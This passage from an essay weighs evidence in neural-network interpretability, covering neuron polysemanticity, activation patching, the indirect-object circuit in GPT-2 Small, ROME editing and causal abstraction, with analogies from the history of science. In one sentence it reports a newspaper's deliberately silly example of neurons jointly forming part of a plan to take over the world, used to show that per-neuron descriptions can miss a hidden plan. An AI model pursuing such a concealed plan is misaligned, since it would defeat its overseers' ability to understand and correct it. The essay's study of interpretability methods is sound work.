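The 2020 claim depended on the auxiliary assumption that images made to maximise a neuron's activation show what it responds to in a form people will recognise. InceptionV1 learned from photographs in which V shapes often belong to cats and cars. A program that maximised the activation of a V detector might therefore add whiskers and headlights to the V, and people looking at the image might notice only the whiskers. Cammarata partly attributes the earlier account to weak tools.

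Defenders of the V can protect it in the same way. If a fold-eared cat activated 4e:55 strongly, they could say that its nose and mouth form a small V, or that the image was too unlike the training photographs to be a fair test. Either reply could be correct. Duhem argued that logic alone doesn't tell scientists which assumption to drop, so they need some other way to distinguish a reasonable repair from an excuse.

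Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who had worked with Popper, accepted that scientists protect their theories by changing auxiliary assumptions, and in 1970 he proposed a standard for judging such changes. Each change should predict something the previous version gave no reason to expect, and at least some of the new predictions should turn out to be true. He called a series of changes that meets this standard progressive. He called a series degenerating if its changes only accommodate awkward facts after they appear.

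Astronomy has examples of both outcomes. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where another planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune close to that position. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and Einstein's new theory of gravity explained the oddity instead.

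The V does fairly well on this test. Nobody who thought of 4e:55 as a cat-and-car neuron had reason to expect it to respond to pool tables. But that response is a successful prediction only if Cammarata thought of the V before he tried pool tables. If pool tables were already in the grid of images, they helped to suggest the V and can't also confirm it. The press reports list the images but don't specify whether the V or the pool tables came first. The hundred or so pose neurons are better evidence, because the new way of looking led him to a family of neurons that, to his knowledge, no one had noticed.

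Cammarata has a more direct argument against superposition in this network. Researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He reports that later improvements in architecture, with the same model size and training data, make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixtures, we would expect the improved network to have them too.

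A defender of superposition could reply that the new architecture moves information through the network differently, leaving less for the last layer to store. This is the kind of repair Duhem described, but it makes testable predictions. For example, if it is right, probes should recover fewer properties from the last layer of the improved network than from the last layer of the original. The larger weakness in the argument is the phrase "easy to interpret", since the result depends on applying the same standard to both networks.

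Superposition could also be right about a different part of a model. In a language model, the layers of neurons read from and add to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that models compress many features into this stream along directions that are almost at right angles, but that their neurons don't work this way. She doesn't present this as a settled result, but she argues that compression everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do. Her view would keep much of the original idea but give up its explanation of polysemantic neurons. Whether this change is progressive in Lakatos's sense depends on what else it correctly predicts.

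### How many neurons have one main job

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. He classes the remaining 2–4% as not yet understood. Head Topics notes that these figures depend on particular thresholds and that the work has not been peer reviewed.

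A pole is one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative. The neurons in InceptionV1 pass on only positive activations, but those in many recent language models can do either. As Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, explain in their background section, such a neuron multiplies two quantities, a gate and a second sum called "up". In the usual form, the activation is

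activation = Swish(gate) × up

Swish is a smooth function that returns nearly zero for very negative numbers and nearly the number itself for large positive ones. With a gate of 2, for example, Swish gives about 1.76. If "up" is 3, the activation is about 5.3, and if "up" is −3, it is about −5.3. The neuron then adds its direction to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second.

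Counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look cleaner. If 20 of the 200 poles in 100 neurons lack one main job, 90% of the poles have one. The 20 could belong to anywhere from 10 to 20 neurons, so between 80 and 90 neurons have one main job at each pole. Any of those neurons could still have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. There may be good reasons to treat the poles separately, since the network can use them separately, but 90% of poles having one main job does not mean that 90% of neurons have a single meaning.

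The difference is larger for GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of them in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, and that he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The two percentages measure different things, which is a bigger problem for the comparison than sampling error. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

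The 2023 figure comes from work by Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, including Cammarata. GPT-4 read texts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. A model given only this description then predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of other texts. The score was based on the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The 1.7% are the neurons that scored above 0.7, which means their descriptions accounted for about half of the variation in activation.

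A neuron with one main meaning can still fail that test, because GPT-4 may describe it badly, the simulating model may misapply a good description, or the neuron may also have a lot of weak activity that nobody can explain. The new figure also benefits from better AI tools and from a person's judgement about what belongs together. Some of the rise from 1.7% to 70% is surely real progress in describing neurons, but no one can say how much until both sets of descriptions are scored in the same way. *I Can See Everything* makes the same objection to the jump from 1.7% to 90%, which also involves a change of model.

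### The objection that "one main job" is too loose

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Specialists in general seem to have reacted more coolly. One person quoted in *I Can See Everything* said that the most excited people worked at OpenAI on other things, while interpretability researchers mostly thought the essay was fine.

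The looseness comes mainly from a pattern that Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a developing neuron starts responding to things related to what it already responds to. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as one function with related offshoots. A sceptic could say that a neuron that responds to both a pair of letters and home repairs is a fair example of polysemanticity, and that a long enough chain can relate almost any two things.

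The idea does rule out some results, however. Copies of the model saved during training should show the neuron responding first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to the full phrase. A neuron that acquired two distant meanings at the same time, with nothing in between, would count against the idea. The two theories also predict different results if a network is retrained. According to Cammarata, superposition would let a network group unrelated things in many almost equally good ways. A second network trained from a different random start should then make different groupings, whereas groupings based on real similarity should tend to recur.

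One of his examples is persuasive because the neuron's secondary responses looked so arbitrary. The neuron, in a frontier language model, responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found a random mixture. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali turned up "pr" again. He could not have chosen the description "pr" to fit the encoded text, because he hadn't yet read it. However, this is only one neuron, and he picked it because it was striking.

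*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that polysemanticity is widespread in language models. It argues that methods which try to explain a neuron in a single pass miss several of its meanings, and it uses a group of cooperating AI agents instead. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because "one job with three offshoots" and "four meanings" can describe the same neuron. Nobody can observe the number of meanings directly, and it depends on a rule about when to count two things as one.

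Looking at a neuron's output can also change how many functions it appears to have. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that is active for a password-cracking program and for the fourth Gospel's author. The program is called John the Ripper, and for both of these seemingly unrelated inputs the neuron pushes the model toward producing "John". An existing automatically generated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name.

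Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They used the Jacobian lens to read each neuron's contribution, then tested their findings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Their result is encouraging for Cammarata, but unlike his audit, it concerns what a neuron adds on one occasion. A neuron that is active for ten unrelated reasons could still add only one concept each time if it always added the same word.

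Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. In the newspaper's deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might together form part of a plan to take over the world. Even a correct description of each neuron would miss the plan. This limits what such descriptions can be used for, without settling whether they are true.

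### Guards against a flexible description

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) gave researchers a warning about this problem well before the dispute. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, using several collections of text. A neuron's top sentences within one collection often seemed to share a simple pattern, but its top sentences in another collection shared a different one. Someone with a single collection would have given the neuron a clear label and had no reason to doubt it. The patterns differed partly because each collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

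The result is awkward for both sides. A believer in polysemantic neurons can say that each collection revealed a different meaning, and Cammarata could say that a broader concept would cover them all. In either case, a researcher should write her description from some collections and test it on another she has not looked at.

A researcher also needs to look beyond a neuron's strongest activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on ten images and 1 on a thousand others. The ten images may fit a simple description, but they account for only 100 of the 1,100 units of activation, or about 9%. When Bills and colleagues scored descriptions on randomly chosen text alone, without the texts that activated each neuron most, the share of GPT-2 XL's neurons with descriptions above the 0.7 threshold fell from 1.7% to about 0.2%.

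Weak activations may not matter to the network, in which case a description can safely ignore them, but researchers need to measure whether this is so. Tigges and colleagues, whose paper of 10 November is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, look for each neuron's critical activations and examine what happens as they sort activations by strength. They also compare neurons with random directions. This control is valuable because if random directions were as easy to describe as neurons, the descriptions would reflect the describer's ingenuity more than the network.

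They then test descriptions in several ways. In a detection test, someone who has only the description has to pick out the inputs that activate the neuron. In a simulation test, they have to predict the activations themselves, as in the 2023 work. Input synthesis is the hardest test for a vague description to pass, because it requires writing new inputs that should activate the neuron and then running them. The paper concludes that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. These tests largely answer the complaint about looseness, since a description that is too broad will predict activations that don't occur. They still leave some judgements about counting, as with the paper's example of a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for "tornado".

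A description's score depends on which inputs are tested, as the four kinds of image show. If a researcher tests equal numbers of each kind, the V description has a correlation of 0.91 with the invented measurements and the cat-and-car description has 0.41. Suppose instead that she tests 100 ordinary images, of which 45 show a cat or car with a V, 45 show none of these things, five show a V without a cat or car, and five show a cat or car without a V. The V description then scores 0.98 and the cat-and-car description 0.90. Both pass a threshold of 0.7, so a researcher who tested only the cat-and-car description would wrongly think that she had confirmed it.

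The researcher should also set her pass mark before the analysis, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* does for its claims about attention heads. For 4e:55, she could write down what counts as a V, including how sharp and large it must be. People who have not seen the activations could then sort 400 new images into the four kinds. Her pass mark might be that V shapes on other objects produce at least two thirds of the activation that pointed cats and cars produce, and that cats and cars without a V produce at most one third.

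In the invented measurements, V shapes on other objects reach 6/8, or 75%, and pass. Cats and cars without a V reach 3/8, or about 38%, and narrowly fail. Without a rule, she would probably have called this a V detector with a small side response to cats and cars. The rule requires her to report that the simple claim failed, state the weaker claim with its numbers, and collect new images to test it.

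## Does a successful intervention show the mechanism?

A researcher who sets a pass mark in advance and meets it has tested her claim fairly, but she still has to decide which claim the result supports. In interpretability, the result is usually that she changed something inside a network and the output changed as she predicted. People draw conclusions of very different strength from such results.

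### Four claims of rising strength

The table ranks four such conclusions from weakest to strongest. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to justify the step from each conclusion to the next, among other inferences, and each step needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe can read it from the activations | Whether the network uses it |
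| The part makes a difference | Ablating or patching the part changes the answer | What the part does |
| The part plays this role | Changing one specific thing the part carries has the effects that the role predicts | Where its input comes from and what uses its output |
| The parts form this arrangement | Interrupting single connections, or altering several parts together, has the effects that the arrangement predicts | Whether another arrangement predicts the same effects |

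Successful steering is weaker evidence for a mechanism than it seems, because the researcher may have added more of a direction than any ordinary input produces. The direction might therefore make no difference in ordinary runs.

### How GPT-2 Small finds the other name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) makes claims at all of these levels about GPT-2 Small, and other researchers have since re-examined the same parts of the model. The task is to complete sentences that contain two names, such as "When Mary and John had lunch, John gave the bill to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". A simple procedure for getting it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

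Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a logit that was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and the right name's logit was higher in 99.3% of sentences. These figures compare only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it also counts an answer as wrong when the model ranks some other word first.

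GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that account for most of the model's performance on the task and sorted them into seven classes. A head "attends" to a position in the text when it takes information from it.

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- Induction heads produce the same signal by a different route.
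- Previous token heads supply the induction heads, as the earlier head does in the "cat sat" circuit.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name mover heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, which is now "Mary", into the answer.
- Negative name mover heads lower the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the cost of confident mistakes.
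- Backup name mover heads do not normally move the right name to the answer, but they take over this job if the name mover heads stop working.

To knock out a head, the researchers replaced its output with the head's average output over sentences from the same template that mention three different random names. The average keeps the information that a name belongs at this point but removes the information about which name occurs twice. They also invented path patching, which replaces a head's output only in the input to one chosen later part of the model, so the effect cannot pass through any other attention head first.

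The researchers worked backwards from the answer. They patched the connections from each head to the logits and found three heads that strongly push the output towards the right name, which supports the claim that these heads affect the answer. To find out what the heads do, they calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five output tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head, which is good evidence that the heads' role is to copy names. The researchers then patched the connections into these three name mover heads and found four S-inhibition heads. When they interrupted those connections, the name mover heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", as the proposed arrangement predicts.

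They next knocked out every head outside the circuit. The average logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit's share of the full model's performance was

(3.56 − 0.46) / 3.56 = 0.87

The layers of neurons stayed intact. When the researchers did remove all but the first of these layers, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit describes only the attention heads.

Wang and colleagues doubted that a score of 87% was enough. If the circuit includes everything that matters, knocking out some of its heads should affect the circuit and the full model equally. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But when the researchers searched for sets that made the circuit and the model differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the effect they were trying to explain. A simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads was about as faithful as theirs.

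The simpler circuit illustrates Lin and Liu's point that "Validation is not identification", since a rival can score just as well. They criticise Wang and colleagues for never stating the assumption that the circuit includes every route to the answer. This is a little unfair, because Wang and colleagues tested that assumption by searching for bad sets of heads, and reported that the circuit failed the test.

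Later work supports the outline of the circuit but makes the roles of single heads less clear. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) looked for directions that carry the order of the two names and tested whether swapping the values along them switched the model's answer. The signal was clearest in the attention heads of layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found two of the S-inhibition heads. Swapping the signal in any single head of that layer switched no answers, and swapping it in those two together switched fewer than 20%. The full effect required all the heads in the layer. These results count against the idea that one or two heads produce the whole effect, but they don't show that single heads have no role, because a head that supplies a tenth of a signal may never switch an answer by itself.

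### When other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads unexpectedly, when they knocked out all three name mover heads at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Someone who had run this experiment first would probably have concluded that the three heads hardly matter.

Researchers call this self-repair, and it is the same kind of compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured in Chinchilla 7B. Removing the name mover heads changes the input to later parts of the model, where other heads begin to copy the name, so the total effect on the answer is almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues saw this when they repeated the path patching after the knockout and found new heads acting directly on the answer.

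They studied the eight strongest of these. Four already behaved much like name mover heads before the knockout. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one mostly attended to and copied the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. So only some of the eight look like spare copies of the name mover heads.

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from training that randomly switches off parts of the model. Chinchilla 7B self-repairs without such training, so this is unlikely to be a general explanation. Hu and colleagues cite work by Rushing and Nanda in which the amount of compensation also varied between inputs, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed percentage.

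Whether the backup heads belong to the mechanism depends on what the researcher wants to explain. They contribute little to the model's ordinary answer, so an explanation of that answer could leave most of them out. But a researcher who wants to predict the effects of editing the model has to include them.

### A patch that opens a new route

Self-repair can hide a part that matters. Patching can also make a part seem to matter when it doesn't, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated. The problem arises when a researcher patches a single direction in a layer and leaves the rest of the layer alone:

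patched activation = original + (amount in source − amount in original) × direction

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first has an activation of 1 when Mary's name comes first and −1 when John's does, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is always 0. A positive value would make the network behave as if Mary's name came first, and a negative value as if John's did. The layer's activations are therefore (1, 0) for one order and (−1, 0) for the other. The network gets the order of the names by a route that bypasses this layer.

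The researcher now patches from a Mary-first run into a John-first run. If she patches the first neuron, nothing happens, because nothing reads it. If she patches the second, she replaces 0 with 0. But if she patches the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), the behavior changes. The component along this direction is 0.71 in the Mary-first run and −0.71 in the John-first run, so she adds about 1.42 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1). The activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second neuron now has a value that no sentence produces, and the network behaves as if Mary's name came first.

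In the intervention, the first neuron supplied the difference between the two sentences and the second supplied the effect on the answer. In an ordinary run neither neuron passes anything on, so the diagonal direction does not carry the order of the names, though she would naturally conclude that it does. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the first neuron's "disconnected" and one like the second's "dormant". In Woodward's terms, the intervention changed the answer by a route other than the one she was trying to test.

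They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, in a layer of neurons that Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute significantly. They used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by automatic optimisation, and tested that direction on new names and templates. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream just after that layer, which all the later heads read. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A share above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

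| What they patched | In the layer of neurons | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching one direction in the layer of neurons had a large effect, but patching the whole layer, including that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Most of the effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part. (For the residual stream, they counted a part as disconnected if the three name mover heads cannot read it.) Such directions are probably common. The layer has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so changes along at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights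 with random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had learned to store the order of the names there.

Wu and colleagues, who include the inventors of the search method, reject the word "illusion". They argue that Makelov and colleagues had found ordinary facts about how networks represent things, and that directions everyone accepts also fail Makelov and colleagues' test. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, which copies a number x. Its middle layer holds (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, so the third number is the obvious route from x to the output. If x is 1 and a researcher patches the third number from a run in which x is 5, the output becomes 5. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with what remains gives an output of only 1.8.

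The result depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a direction of length 1, and at that length the remainder is about (0, 0.89, 0.45). Patching with it adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the middle layer, and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The obvious route therefore passes, although Wu and colleagues thought correcting the length would make the discrepancy worse. The misleading direction in the toy network also passes, because there is only one output to restore, so this example can't settle the argument for either side.

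They also point out that the patch in the layer of neurons switched only 4.2% of answers, which they would call a failure to find anything. A percentage of the logit difference can look impressive when the model was nearly undecided to begin with, but here the average difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of that difference lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1.

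The remaining disagreement is about how to divide the model's activations into parts. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel and that a patch along one direction separates. They think it unlikely that this happens in every layer where such a direction exists. They also accept that, in the toy network, describing the middle layer with different axes swaps the real route and the misleading one. Doing the same in GPT-2 Small would require mixing activations from different components, and they argue that heads and layers of neurons do different enough jobs to be kept separate. On present evidence, they have the better case about how the model ordinarily does this task, although the patch does show that somebody could control the answer from that layer.

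### Editing a fact where it may not be stored

The same gap between control and explanation appears in research on how language models store facts. Meng and colleagues wanted to find where a model stores, for example, the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, Causal Tracing, adds random noise to the words "The Space Needle", which in one example lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. It then restores the original activations at one place in the model at a time. Places where this brings the answer back presumably contain information about the fact.

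On average, these places were in the early and middle layers of neurons. Meng and colleagues therefore built an editing method, ROME, that changes the weights of one such layer so that it produces a new output for a particular subject. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, for example, the model might place it in Rome. The edits worked very well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were in those layers.

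Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, already knew. For each fact they ran Causal Tracing, edited the model at one of nine layers, and measured how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer:

Rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

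The success of an edit does not show where a fact was stored, because edits did not generally work better at layers where tracing found more of the fact. At layer 6, the usual place for edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

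Part of the reason is that nearly every edit succeeded. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. High scores at almost every layer also make a successful edit poor evidence that the layer stores the fact. Suppose edits work 99% of the time at layers that store the fact and 96% of the time at layers that don't. A successful edit then multiplies the odds that the layer stores the fact by 99/96, or about 1.03. A researcher who began at even odds should now be about 51% confident.

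Hase and colleagues changed the editing problem to try to restore the connection between tracing results and editing success. In the version closest to Causal Tracing, the editor had to recover the right answer from a noisy subject, and tracing results had some relation to success. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer. Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as a reasonable way to locate information, and their experiment doesn't show that it identifies the wrong places.

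Makelov and colleagues' work on dormant directions offers an explanation. They showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit does almost the same thing as an intervention on one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention's rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new route through a layer that had nothing to do with the fact, which is fine if the goal is only to change the model's answer.

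### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter test. The researcher writes a simple algorithm and assigns each of its steps to some part of the network's activations. She then makes matching changes to the algorithm and the network and checks whether their outputs still agree.

For the task with two names, Wu and colleagues used an algorithm with two steps. It determines whether the repeated name came first, and then outputs the name in the other position. In "When Mary and John had lunch, John gave the bill to", the repeated name came second, so the algorithm outputs the first name, "Mary". In a source sentence that begins "When John and Mary", it came first. An interchange intervention copies the result of the first step from the source into the original run. The algorithm now proceeds as if the repeated name had come first and outputs "John". The researcher copies the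 matching activations between the network's two runs and sees whether it also says "John". The score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

Accuracy = (interventions after which network and algorithm agree) / (interventions tried)

If they agree in 140 of 200 cases, the accuracy is 70%. Wu and colleagues found about 70% for one direction in the residual stream after layer 8, and 4% for a direction in that layer's neurons. The accuracy also depends on the choice of sentence pairs. If the names come in the same order in half of the pairs, the algorithm predicts no change for those pairs, and a direction with no effect would score 50%. An overall score of 70% would then mean that only 40% of the predicted changes occurred. Even a score of 100%, as Wu and colleagues say, shows agreement only for the interventions performed.

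Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests whether the details an explanation treats as irrelevant really are irrelevant. If a researcher thinks that a head passes on only the position of the repeated name, she can replace the head's output with its output on any other sentence where that position is the same. The model's answer should stay roughly the same, even though all the names are different. Scrubbing makes such replacements throughout the network, choosing inputs at random from those the explanation treats as equivalent. If performance collapses, the explanation has left something out. The method's weakness is that vague explanations pass more easily, because they permit fewer replacements. An explanation on which every detail of every activation matters permits no replacements at all, so it passes perfectly.

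### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network can pass such tests. They trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two middle layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

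They first tested every possible circuit by running it with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret all the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with their activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps of either algorithm with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

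As the middle layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the search from circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one in the search from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

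These counts overstate how many different explanations there are. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by one neuron, and a single neuron can have several correct labels. Suppose a neuron adds its two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if the researcher sets the threshold between 0 and 1, and AND if she sets it between 1 and 2. The description "it adds the inputs" covers both. But even if only a tiny fraction of the 45,543 are really different, a perfect score doesn't pick out a single mechanism.

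In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more damaging result about causal abstraction, that under fairly weak conditions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if its activations may be transformed in any reversible way. Researchers usually transform each layer's activations before comparing a network with an algorithm, because a step of the algorithm may correspond to a direction and not to particular neurons. The definition requires only that this transformation, which Sutter and colleagues call an alignment map, be reversible, but researchers nearly always use a linear one, which amounts to choosing new axes. The conditions for the proof include that different inputs always produce different activations in the middle layers, and that those activations can lead to every possible output.

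This is roughly because a sufficiently complicated map can do the computation itself. If every input produces distinct activations, the map can identify the input from them and work out the algorithm's next step. If every output is reachable, the map can also find activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The researcher then attributes the map's computation to the network. Sutter and colleagues matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the two-name task and got 100% accuracy, although an untrained model can't do the task.

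A common reply is that all sciences have this problem. More than one theory always fits the evidence, which philosophers call underdetermination. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists use both and aren't troubled by this. Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable as long as each lets us predict and control the behaviour.

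The comparison with mechanics fits the small networks poorly. The two formulations of mechanics predict the same result for every possible experiment, whereas two circuits made of different neurons imply different results when someone damages one of them inside the full network. They scored equally only because the test ran each circuit alone. Wang and colleagues describe a model in which two identical circuits work side by side and either is enough for the right answer. Each circuit is perfectly faithful, but neither is *the* mechanism, and knocking out each in turn and then both together would reveal this. Much of what Méloux and colleagues found may be underdetermination of this kind, which further experiments could resolve. The pragmatic view doesn't avoid the issue, because explanations that predict the same ordinary answers can imply different edits to the model.

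The reply does not work at all for unrestricted maps. Foucault could test Newton's theory of light because the theory ruled out some results, but a method that can match any algorithm to any network rules out none. More interventions of the same sort won't help if the researcher can choose a new map each time. She has to restrict the map beforehand, and that restriction is an assumption about how networks represent things. Linear maps avoid the trivial result, but Sutter and colleagues point to evidence that networks represent some things in non-linear ways, which a linear map could miss. They also found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. How simple a map can be, compared with the map an untrained network needs, may therefore be better evidence than accuracy alone.

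### Experiments on which rivals disagree

Wang and colleagues ran one experiment that is an example of a better test. They knew that the duplicate token and induction heads send the S-inhibition heads some signal about "John", but not whether it was the name itself or the position where the name first occurred. Since these usually go together, an ordinary ablation would damage both. They instead patched in the heads' outputs from sentences in which only one of the two was different, and compared the resulting fall in the logit difference with the fall caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves.

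| Change in the source sentence | Prediction if the signal is the name | Prediction if it is the position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different name, same position | Large fall | Little or no fall | Less than 8% of the comparison |
| Different position | Little or no fall | Large fall | At least 88% of the comparison |

The result in either row could have refuted the idea that these heads send the position, but both results contradict the rival idea instead. The test can distinguish the two ideas because they predict different results, as in the test of neuron 4e:55 with four kinds of image.

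The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by excluding repeated names, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23% of these cases, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. To check whether any extra sentence would have this effect, they also tried one about John, and the rate was only 0.4%.

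This rules out confusion from extra text as the explanation, but anyone who suspected that the model looks for the name that occurs once could have predicted the mistake without examining the circuit. Wang and colleagues admit that people could have found such sentences with enough effort. They did notice that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John". To test whether this causes the mistake, a researcher could patch in those heads' outputs from a matching sentence in which only "John" is repeated. If the heads are responsible, the model should go back to answering "Mary". If the mistake arises elsewhere, the model should keep answering "John" about as often as before.

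## The comparison with cell biology: real parts or products of the instrument

Engineers built GPT-2 Small out of attention heads, so those heads are parts of the model whether or not anyone studies them, but the features a sparse autoencoder finds might not be. A researcher gets these features by training the autoencoder, a second network that would return a list of features from almost any numbers she gave it. She therefore has to find out whether the features belong to the model or to the autoencoder. Biologists have faced the same problem with structures they saw under microscopes. They once dismissed a real part of the cell as an artifact of preparing the sample, and they spent years proposing functions for another part that did not exist.

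### Cork, crystals and cells

In *Micrographia* (1665), Robert Hooke described a thin slice of cork as a honeycomb of tiny compartments, which he called cells. He counted about 60 of them along an eighteenth of an inch, which makes 1,080 to the inch and about 1.26 billion to the cubic inch. The cells explained why cork is light and springy, since most of it is trapped air. Anyone could check those properties without a microscope, so Hooke had a reason to trust the image besides the image itself. He found similar compartments in other plants, but he did not suggest that all living things consist of them.

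Olah and colleagues modelled their three claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that it is both a separate entity and a building block of organisms. Biologists still accept both claims. His third claim, that cells form freely, much as crystals do, was wrong. In this account, which he adapted from the botanist Matthias Schleiden, a nucleus appears in a formless fluid and the rest of the cell grows around it. Schwann could see nuclei and cells of many sizes through the microscope, but he had to guess the order in which they formed.

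Robert Remak studied dividing cells in animal embryos and argued in the early 1850s that new cells come only from the division of old ones. He hardened frogs' eggs to make their membranes visible, and saw that the membranes took part in the division. Rudolf Virchow made the idea famous in 1855. Remak's work refuted Schwann's third claim and strengthened the other two. Because a cell has a boundary and produces more cells, biologists now had grounds for treating it as a unit regardless of how it looked through a lens.

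### The Golgi apparatus and the mesosome

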